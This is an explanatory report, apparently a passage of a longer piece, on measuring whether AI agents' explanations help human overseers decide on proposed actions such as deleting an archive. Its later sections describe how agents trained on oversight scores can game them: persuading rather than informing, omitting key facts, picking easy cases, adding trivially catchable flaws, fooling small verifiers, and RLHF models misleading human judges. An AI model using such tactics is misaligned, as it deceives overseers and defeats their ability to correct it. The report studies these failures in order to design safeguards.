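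Well-placed confidence can't protect an overseer from an omission that nothing in the case hints at. Suppose one in ten reports of a clean year-long search omits a long logging fault. The chance of harm is about 11% in those cases and 6% in the others, or 6.4% overall. An overseer who answers 6.4% every time is calibrated across all the clean reports and is right to approve each deletion given what they know. But they will also approve every deletion in which the fault should have stopped them, with the same confidence as the rest.

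## Testing under time pressure, with one attempt and no feedback

An archive overseer might get the agent's deletion request ten minutes before a meeting, having never judged one before, and never hear whether anyone needed the files. Participants in experiments usually judge a series of similar cases, have plenty of time and know they are being tested. Haduong (2025) argues in *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* that this gap between laboratory studies and real use limits what researchers know about how AI affects people's behaviour. Most of the differences make an explanation look more helpful than it would be at work, but some can make it look less helpful.

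| In a typical experiment | In a real deference query | Likely error in the measured benefit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge many similar cases | The case may be the overseer's first | Too high if people learn what to check, too low if they get bored | Analyse first decisions only, or give each person an unfamiliar type of case |
| People may learn the right answer after each case | The overseer seldom finds out | Too high if people learn when to doubt the AI | Give no answers until the test is over |
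| People have plenty of time | The overseer has a deadline and other duties | Too high for catching errors, possibly too low for the gain over no help | Copy the real deadlines and interruptions |
| Advice comes with every case | The agent asks only now and then | Too high if people check occasional advice less | Spread the requests among other work |
| People know it is a test | The request is part of the day's work | Too high if people read more carefully than usual | Hide test items in ordinary work |

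The evidence on feedback is mixed. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, explanations were associated with better results only when people also had feedback, but participants in Bowman and colleagues' trial barely improved even though they saw every correct answer.

### Deadlines

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short explanation with each recommendation. Some people saw this advice immediately, and others saw it only after making their own choice. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Those under time pressure saw a clock with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien,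 but they could keep working after it ran out.

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Score with advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Score when deciding first | 79% | 76% |
| Bad advice followed, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Bad advice followed, deciding first | 36% | 44% |

When the AI's advice came first, people followed bad advice significantly more often under time pressure. Yet the AI's apparent benefit over no help rose from 11 points to 23, because time pressure hurt people without the AI even more. The 12-point increase has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could be due to chance. An evaluator who looked only at the benefit over no help might conclude that time pressure made the explanation more useful, when it had made overseers worse at stopping errors.

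In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Once people had completed a timed block, they behaved much the same way in untimed ones. An evaluator should therefore assign different overseers to the timed and untimed conditions.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to form their own answer from the time they had to consider the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI less often when they had less time to consider its suggestion, which seems to contradict the alien experiment. The effect of the time they had to form their own answer depended on the task.

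One possible explanation is that people who run out of time keep whatever answer they already have. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, that was the participants' own answer, but for people who see the advice first, it is the AI's. An archive overseer reads the agent's recommendation before forming a view, so a deadline is more likely to cause hasty approvals.

Overseers may not notice that they rely more on an AI's advice under time pressure. In the pathology task in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1, while average confidence fell only from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5.

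The form of the deadline matters too. Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* summarises a meta-analysis of 83 papers. Studies that compared a time limit with no limit found more risk-taking than those that compared a tight limit with a loose one. The evaluator should therefore copy the deadline overseers face, including what happens when it passes. If an unanswered request leaves the archive in place, the evaluator should count it as a refusal. The request should arrive while the overseer is doing something else, such as answering customers' emails, and a colleague could interrupt a randomly chosen half of the overseers partway through.

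### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing is one possible defence against hasty approvals. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 people. They had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a photograph of a meal and choose a replacement, with advice from a simulated AI that misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. In the three forcing designs, people decided before seeing the AI's advice, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

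When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with ordinary explanations and 48% with forcing. They identified the right ingredient 8% of the time with ordinary explanations and 27% with forcing, compared with 49% for people without any AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56% with ordinary explanations and 57% with forcing. These averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. An archive overseer might accept that loss in return for less over-reliance, since a harmful approval is ten times as bad as a needless refusal. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an overseer with a choice might switch them off.

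Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a deference query. In that study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error such as a missing step. Before giving their final judgement, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

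People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who considered a changed step. But none of the groups that answered extra questions differed significantly from the group that had none, so the study doesn't show that the questions helped. With 45 to 60 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit. People also rated the question about a changed step as more helpful, even though those who answered it accepted flawed work most often.

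Asking the archive overseer to decide before reading the explanation would achieve little, because they would have only the base rate and should always refuse. People in the meal experiment could at least study the photograph before deciding. It may work better to ask overseers, after they read the explanation, what would have to be true for the deletion to be safe. An overseer who answers that the logs must have covered the whole year has a reason to check whether they did.

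An evaluator can also introduce forcing by accident. Asking for an estimate of the chance of harm before showing the explanation makes the overseer think about the case, which may improve the decision. But experts who have already worked out their own answer may pay less attention to the AI's, even when it is right, a concern Swaroop and colleagues raise, citing *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging. The evaluator can measure either effect by asking only a random half of the overseers for the early estimate.

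### The first decision

Researchers often discard a participant's first decision, the one that most resembles a real overseer's. In the meal experiment, the researchers treated the first question in each block as practice and left it out of the analysis. In the alien experiments, people solved practice puzzles with feedback, and the AI's first two recommendations were always the best answer. Of the 403 people who started the main experiment, 75 failed the practice and could not continue. These choices are reasonable for studying settled behaviour, but a company's overseers would have to answer requests even if they would have failed the practice.

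To measure how well overseers make their first decision, the evaluator can limit practice to how the screen works, put the cases in random order, and compare overseers who get the explanation with those who get only a recommendation, using just the first case each person sees. Suppose overseers get 72% of first decisions right with the explanation and 70% without it, but 88% and 75% by the tenth case. The explanation mainly helps people who have learned to use it. An overseer who gets one request a year would gain only two points, which an average over all ten cases would hide.

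The evaluator can get several decisions from each person by changing the type of case. An overseer might judge a deletion, then a payment, then a request for access to customer records. What they learn about log searches from the deletion won't help much with the payment, although they will still become familiar with how the agent writes.

Getting advice only occasionally may also make people less critical of it. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who got advice at the start of only some puzzles followed bad advice more often than people who got it at the start of every puzzle, but only when there was no time pressure. A test in which every case has an explanation could therefore underestimate over-reliance on an agent that seldom asks.

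### How people answer permission requests at work

Coding agents produce far more approval decisions than any experiment. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, though users can still choose to approve actions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests they received. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

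A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user refuses all 10 and also refuses 20 safe ones out of caution. A careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careless user refuses, on average, 3% of the harmful ones.

Most of the requests are probably safe. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the original default settings were deliberately conservative and asked about every file change. Programmers can often undo a file change, so it can make sense to approve it now and check it later. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but they may reject a plan simply because they want something else, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure attention either.

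The 97% figure also leaves out many decisions. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests, which removed some of the people most willing to approve anything. About half of command-line users had written rules that automatically allow certain commands, which removed routine requests and would tend to lower the approval rate for the remaining ones. Some people choose carefully which actions to review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who automates approvals for all his own code but reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams.

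Deference queries are different because the agent asks only when it is unsure. If only 80 of 100 archives are safe to delete and an overseer approves deleting 97, at least 17 of those approvals are harmful. The evaluator can recognize that 97% approval rate as alarming only by knowing how many archives are safe to delete.

### Hiding tests in ordinary work

Planted requests are much better evidence than approval rates. Anthropic arranged for 1,053 paid testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no effect. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

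The study was large enough to estimate that figure to within about 2 percentage points, but the figure may not apply to people working on their own projects, who have more to lose. Anthropic was also comparing people with the automated reviewer that it wanted to make the default. The company doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they did so 3% of the time, as users do at work, their *d′* would be about 0.8, which would mean they had some ability to recognise danger but rarely refused commands.

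Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely cause, but testers who approved quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. An evaluator can separate these explanations by choosing the position of the planted request at random and having everyone complete the same number of requests. Sterz and colleagues argue that if a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the overseer lacks the self-control that effective oversight requires. In that case, the remedy is to change the job, for instance by sending fewer requests.

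Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety systems. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own review method. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, so riskier work may have ended up in the manual group.

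A company can hide test items in the same way. The agent submits a planted request to delete a real archive, and the system keeps the archive even if the overseer approves. The company should tell overseers beforehand that it runs such tests, though not when, and have someone ready to answer if an overseer calls the legal department. It should use each planted case only once, because overseers talk to one another. It shouldn't judge anyone on a single item, since an overseer who catches 80% of flaws still misses one in five. Giving similar items to other overseers in an announced test would show how much performance improves when overseers know they are being tested.

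### What single-attempt tests cost

If each overseer makes only one decision, the test needs many overseers. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of right decisions in two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose overseers are right 74% of the time with a bare recommendation and 84% with the explanation. Each group then needs *n* = 7.84 × (0.1924 + 0.1344) / 0.01, or about 256 people. Adding a no-help group of the same size brings the total to 768. If the explanation raised the rate only to 79%, each group would need about 1,120 people.

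A long explanation might help an overseer who has ten minutes but be useless to one who has only a minute, so testing the effect of deadlines requires more participants. To find out whether a deadline eliminates the ten-point benefit, the evaluator needs four groups of about 560 people, or more than 2,200 in total.

Collecting several decisions from each person reduces the number of people needed, but 20 decisions from one person are less informative than one each from 20 people, because the same person's decisions tend to be correlated. For example, Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would follow the most bad advice in the second half of a session from how people behaved in the first half. If any two decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, a test with 20 decisions per person needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many decisions as a test with one per person, which comes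 to about 37 people per group. This design is useful for overseers who will handle many requests, but it measures their average performance instead of their first attempt.

A company with 20 overseers has too few for a single-attempt test. It could recruit people with similar jobs elsewhere, or ask participants for the probability of harm as well as a decision, since a probability gives more information than a yes or no. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, about 127 people per group would be enough to detect the same effect. The evaluator would still have to check that the estimates cross the 1 in 11 threshold.

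When flaws are rare in practice, single-attempt tests have the advantage that half the test proposals can be flawed without making anyone suspicious, because each person sees only one. The proposals should cover many archives, or the result may depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

A test in which no overseer fails also needs many participants to show that the failure rate is low. Suppose 100 overseers each see one harmful proposal and all refuse it. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%, which would still allow about 30 harmful approvals in 1,000 such proposals. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 overseers with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. One failure among the original 100 would raise the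 limit to 4.7%.

### When models can stand in for people

An evaluator can use language models to try out many versions of a test before paying anyone to take it. This helps find faults in the materials, such as a question with two defensible answers or a planted flaw that can't be detected from what the overseer sees. But language models are a poor way to estimate how often hurried or tired people make mistakes. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted, so it would not have revealed that the testers got worse as the session went on.

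That study also shows that a model's decisions can differ greatly from people's. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused, so the two agreed on only 247 commands, or 23%. Two unrelated sets of decisions with the same refusal rates would agree about 22% of the time. The low agreement isn't a defect, because Anthropic built the reviewer to replace people, not to imitate them. But an evaluator who had used it as a stand-in for human overseers would have expected them to stop about 89% of dangerous commands.

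This reviewer couldn't test an explanation because, according to Anthropic, it sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's own messages. Anthropic withholds them so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

To validate a model as a stand-in for people, the evaluator should give both the same cases under the conditions of the planned test. The evaluator should compare their decisions case by case, because the model and the people could each approve 60% of deletions but choose different ones. The evaluator should also check whether the model correctly predicts which explanations help people most, using explanations that were not used to choose the model or write its instructions.

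Validating a stand-in can take as much work as the test the stand-in is meant to replace. With 256 people per group, a ten-point benefit has a margin of error of about 7 points, so predictions of 4 and 16 points would both be consistent with the result. Halving that margin takes four times as many people. That work is worthwhile only if the evaluator will use the stand-in for many explanations, and the evaluator has to repeat it whenever the model or the type of case changes.

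Even a validated stand-in is best used to choose which explanations to test on people. For example, a model could rank 20 drafts of the archive explanation, and the evaluator could then test the top three on people. Also testing one draft that the model ranked near the bottom would show whether its ranking had missed something that helps real overseers.

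## What happens when an AI is trained on these measures

A developer who can score drafts of an explanation can also reward the agent for writing drafts that score well. This training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, and the score then tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure, which is known as Goodhart's law. A quiz on the facts can show what overseers learned from an explanation written without regard to the quiz, but it is much weaker evidence if thousands of rounds of training have shaped the explanation to raise the score.

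Choosing the highest-scoring of several existing drafts can also exploit a measure's flaws, but less than training does. Suppose a draft's score rises both with how much overseers learn from it and with how persuasive it is, and that these two effects are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 20 drafts will then score about 13 points above average, and on average half of that gain will come from what overseers learned. Training can produce drafts far outside the original range, and it will favour whichever effect is easier to increase. If that is persuasion, the score could keep rising while overseers learn nothing more.

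### How each score can rise without knowledge

Rewarding an agent for approvals encourages it to persuade. Rewarding agreement with the reference decision is better but may not be enough. In the earlier archive trial, the informative explanation beat the persuasive one by only 1.5 points, so training would only weakly favour informing over persuading. When half the recommendations were wrong, the gap was 27.5 points. Training on many cases with wrong recommendations therefore gives the agent a much stronger incentive to supply facts that let the overseer reject them.

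The agent can also raise the agreement rate by choosing what to ask. Suppose it asks about 50 clear cases and 50 doubtful ones, and overseers match the reference decision in 95% of the clear cases and 70% of the doubtful ones, for an overall agreement rate of 82.5%. If the agent asks about another 100 clear cases, the rate rises to about 89%. If it instead decides the doubtful cases itself, the rate rises to 95%, but the overseers no longer see the cases where the company needed them.

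An agent can also raise the agreement rate by finding out less, if the reference decision counts only what the agent and the overseer know. When the agent searches only thirty days of logs, overseers should refuse every deletion, which is easy to get right. An agent that searched thirty days of logs instead of a year could therefore raise the agreement rate to 100% while reducing the most the company could gain from 3 per query to 0.

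Training an agent on how well the overseer answers fact questions encourages it to explain only what the questions cover. If they always cover the length of the log search and customers' access, the agent can put both facts in the first line and leave out the eleven-month logging fault. The overseer then answers every question correctly but approves a deletion they should have refused.

An agent trained on error detection can raise its score by adding flaws that are easy to catch. Suppose overseers catch 10 of the 20 flawed proposals an agent makes. If the agent adds 20 proposals that name an obviously wrong folder, and overseers catch them all, the error-detection rate rises from 50% to 75%, even though the 10 harmful proposals they missed before still get through.

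Prediction scores rise if the explanation gives away the answer, for instance by adding "I would recommend deletion in almost any case like this." They also rise if the agent adopts a simpler rule, such as deleting everything unread for thirty days, even if its recommendations get worse.

Training an agent on calibration rewards vague explanations. If the agent says only that some old archives turn out to be needed, a sensible overseer will estimate the risk at the base rate, which is perfectly calibrated. The full Brier score penalises this vagueness, but the agent can still get a good (low) score by asking mostly about archives with a 1% chance of harm. An overseer who answers 1% every time would then score about 0.01.

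The recovered share is harder to raise without better decisions, because it measures what the decisions are worth. But the measure still depends on how the evaluator values those decisions. If the company counts only harm that appears within six months, an agent gets full credit for deleting files that the auditors need once a year.

### Rewarding human approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model better at its task or only better at seeming right.

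Researchers trained small language models to answer two-choice questions about long passages and to write programs. They scored the answers with two reward models, one trained on judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple checks that people wrote. Then 35 experienced readers had up to three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, and 10 students had up to ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run.

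| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely made the models' outputs more correct. With the specific reward model, evaluators caught 35% of wrong answers after training, down from 59% before, and their overall accuracy was worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort when judging the trained models' outputs. They still used the full three minutes on the passages, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

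After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The results for the passages are disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The model in training was given only the passage's opening, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough to answer the question. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so only plausible arguments could earn more reward.

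In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and cut passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain with the other two rewards. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result.

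In a reply printed there, Wen and colleagues say that training software often cuts off inputs, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. The critics' objection seems right about ordinary RLHF, since a developer would normally want the model and its judge to have enough information. But in a deference query, the overseer can't see the source either. If a company rewarded the archive agent for approvals from overseers who had read only its explanation, it would reproduce that part of the experiment by design.

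Unlike the model in the experiment, the archive agent has read the file and can often earn approval by being right. Neither the original experiment nor the repeat tested a well-informed model with an uninformed judge. Khan and colleagues' 2024 debate experiments come closer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained only to be persuasive helped both human judges and weaker model judges reach the truth. Those judges heard both sides, but an archive overseer usually hears from one agent. When judges heard from a single adviser, a more persuasive one made them less accurate.

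### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model, the prover, to solve school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. A good verifier should accept the prover's correct solutions and reject wrong ones, even those written to fool it.

In each round of training, the verifier used known answers to learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier trained on examples from both roles, so it learned to catch tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

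To see whether the results carried over to people, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over successive rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as possibly flawed, people got worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions.

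A prover trained only for correct answers solved more problems than one also trained for legibility, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. So explanations can become less clear even when the reward ignores them. To keep explanations clear, the company might have to accept a somewhat less capable archive agent, or have one model find the answer and another explain it.

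The method also depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust and the solutions were hard for people to follow. The researchers can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

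Small verifiers could still be fooled. In a separate attack, the researchers rewarded a prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. They counted the attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size could be fooled this way until the fourth round of retraining, while those a hundredth of its size resisted every attack after the initial round, within the number of training steps tried. Retraining the judge therefore helps, but an agent can easily learn to fool a judge that stays the same while the agent trains against it.

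A company could adapt this for archives by training an agent to explain safe deletions and defend harmful ones, then using both kinds of explanation to train a checker. It would need archives that it already knows are safe or harmful to delete, such as those in a simulated company. The results apply best to overseers like the chief executive who has the code but cannot read it. Kirchner and colleagues contrast their task with debates about hidden stories, pointing out that everything needed to check a maths solution is in the problem and the solution. But an overseer can't use an explanation, however clear, to check for a contract it doesn't mention.

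### Rewarding predictability

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on a prediction test. They added a cue to a two-choice question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. A second model, the simulator, read the first model's reasoning and predicted its answer to the same question without the cue. The first model learned to produce reasoning that made this prediction correct. If its reasoning left out the cue's influence, an untrained copy of the model rewrote the reasoning to mention it, and training favoured the rewritten version.

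They scored the results with the G-mean, which combines two rates:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A simulator that always predicts the same thing about whether the cue mattered gets a G-mean of 0. Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points on general-knowledge questions. On a set of logic questions, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, and wrongly attributed fewer than 3% of the others to the cue. The gains carried over to persuasive cues that the model hadn't seen in training and to other sets of questions. Simply instructing the models to explain themselves faithfully worked much less well.

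The gains were much smaller on more varied changes to the questions, where the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, a simulator that never saw the reasoning also improved, because the model's answers had become more predictable. An evaluator who looked only at the total improvement would have attributed this gain to the explanations. Training barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Even when Hase and Potts trained a model directly on such cues, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

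Rewarding a model for its explanations can also encourage the behaviour they are supposed to reveal. Reasoning helps the simulator mainly when a cue has changed the answer, because the simulator can usually predict the other cases unaided. Extra reward for helpful reasoning therefore also rewards the model for letting cues change its answers. Hase and Potts found that too much extra reward could increase the cues' influence, so they chose a level that kept that influence roughly constant.

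Admitting an influence doesn't remove it. In one example, the trained model reasoned that an action was wrong, then said it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. If an archive agent admitted that it recommended deletion because a manager wanted the space, the overseer would have a good reason to distrust the recommendation, but would still need to find out whether anything depended on the files.

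Karvonen and colleagues tried two kinds of training on the thousands of prompt-editing experiments their CHIVE system had produced. In one, a model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour. This ability carried over to new behaviours, to prompts from another source and to planted cues. In the other, the model learned to write reports on what had caused its behaviour, and was rewarded for matching reports from CHIVE's investigations rather than for helping anyone predict the model.

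Explanations from the untrained models helped none of the five simulators, which differed in ability. After training, explanations helped the weaker simulators but made the stronger ones less accurate. The stronger simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, and the trained models misled them with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An archive explanation could likewise help a newcomer but lead an experienced engineer to abandon a correct judgement.

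Before training, a smaller model almost never said that a planted user opinion had influenced its answer. After training on reports, it said so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't. The problem was that it had learned to give the expected kind of explanation without learning when it was true. With yes-or-no training, the same model said that removing the opinion would change its answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. A much larger model trained on reports distinguished the cases better than the smaller model trained the same way, reporting an influence in 61% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 31% of those where it hadn't.

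### How far the gains carry

Training on a measure can therefore produce real improvements. The helpful provers became easier for people to check, and Hase and Potts's models revealed influences they had previously hidden. The most successful experiments tied the reward to something the trained model couldn't change by sounding convincing, such as a known answer or its own behaviour on another version of the question. This is a reason for the archive to reward decisions that match an informed reference rather than approvals or satisfaction.

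But none of these experiments measured whether training improved decisions about an AI's proposed action. Only Wen and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues tested their trained models on people, and those people judged whether an answer was right. They didn't have to weigh the consequences of each mistake. A company that trains its agent to raise quiz scores or predictability has to test separately whether its overseers decide better.

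### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest safeguard is to keep at least one measure out of training. For example, a developer could train the agent on fact questions and withhold the rate at which overseers catch planted flaws. The withheld measure should depend on knowledge in a different way, since a quiz that only reworded the same questions would have the same weaknesses.

Even if a measure is kept out of the reward, using it to choose between versions can still inflate the chosen version's score. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, and 256 overseers test each one and match the reference decision 80% of the time on average. The highest-scoring version will look about 4.7 percentage points better than average by chance alone. The developer should therefore test the chosen version on new overseers and new cases, and report only that result.

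Testing with new judges and new types of case shows how narrow a gain is. The judges should differ in ability, because a developer who had tested CHIVE's trained explanations only on weak simulators would have called the training a success. The cases should include facts both for and against the proposal, given what Hase and Potts found with the two kinds of cue. If all the training cases were deletions, some of the new ones could be payments. Even so, the new judges may share the old judges' weaknesses, such as trusting precise figures.

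If predictability is part of the reward, the developer should also check that training hasn't changed the agent's recommendations. Karvonen and colleagues penalised a model for drifting from its original behaviour while it learned to answer questions about itself. Its ordinary behaviour stayed almost the same, though its predictions about itself didn't improve. Such a penalty stops an agent from becoming simpler just to be easier to predict, but it also preserves any bad behaviour the agent already had.

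Later audits can catch what the overseers missed. The company could pick 60 past requests at random, including refused ones, and have informed judges read the full files. At two hours per file, this takes 120 hours. The company should keep "deleted" archives in storage until the audit is over, so it can still restore them. Audits can't find a contract that is missing from the file. If their results feed back into the agent's reward, the agent will also be trained to do well on the audits.

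An automated detector that catches an agent built to deceive may miss one that has become misleading through ordinary training. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that had used a model's internal activity to detect planted bad behaviour almost perfectly. It did little better than chance on programs written by the model they had trained.

The developer should also decide in advance when to stop training. One rule is to test the withheld measure at regular points, and to return to the best earlier version if the trained measure keeps rising while the withheld one falls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error-detection rate from 80% to 65%, the developer needs about 135 independent decisions on flawed proposals at each point. The test needs sound proposals too, so that the developer doesn't mistake overseers' growing suspicion for knowledge. With ten checks, the chance of stopping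 because of noise is up to about 22%, so the developer should run a second test after a worrying result before discarding any work.

A rule that stops training only when the withheld measure falls can also miss a failure. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, approval rose while correctness stayed almost flat, so a developer who withheld correctness and waited for it to drop might have kept training. The rule should also stop training when the trained measure has risen by a set amount, say 10 points, and the withheld one hasn't improved. Neither version of the rule helps if both measures miss the same thing. For example, if no quiz question or planted flaw involves a paper contract, both scores can rise while the agent learns to leave paper contracts out of its explanations.
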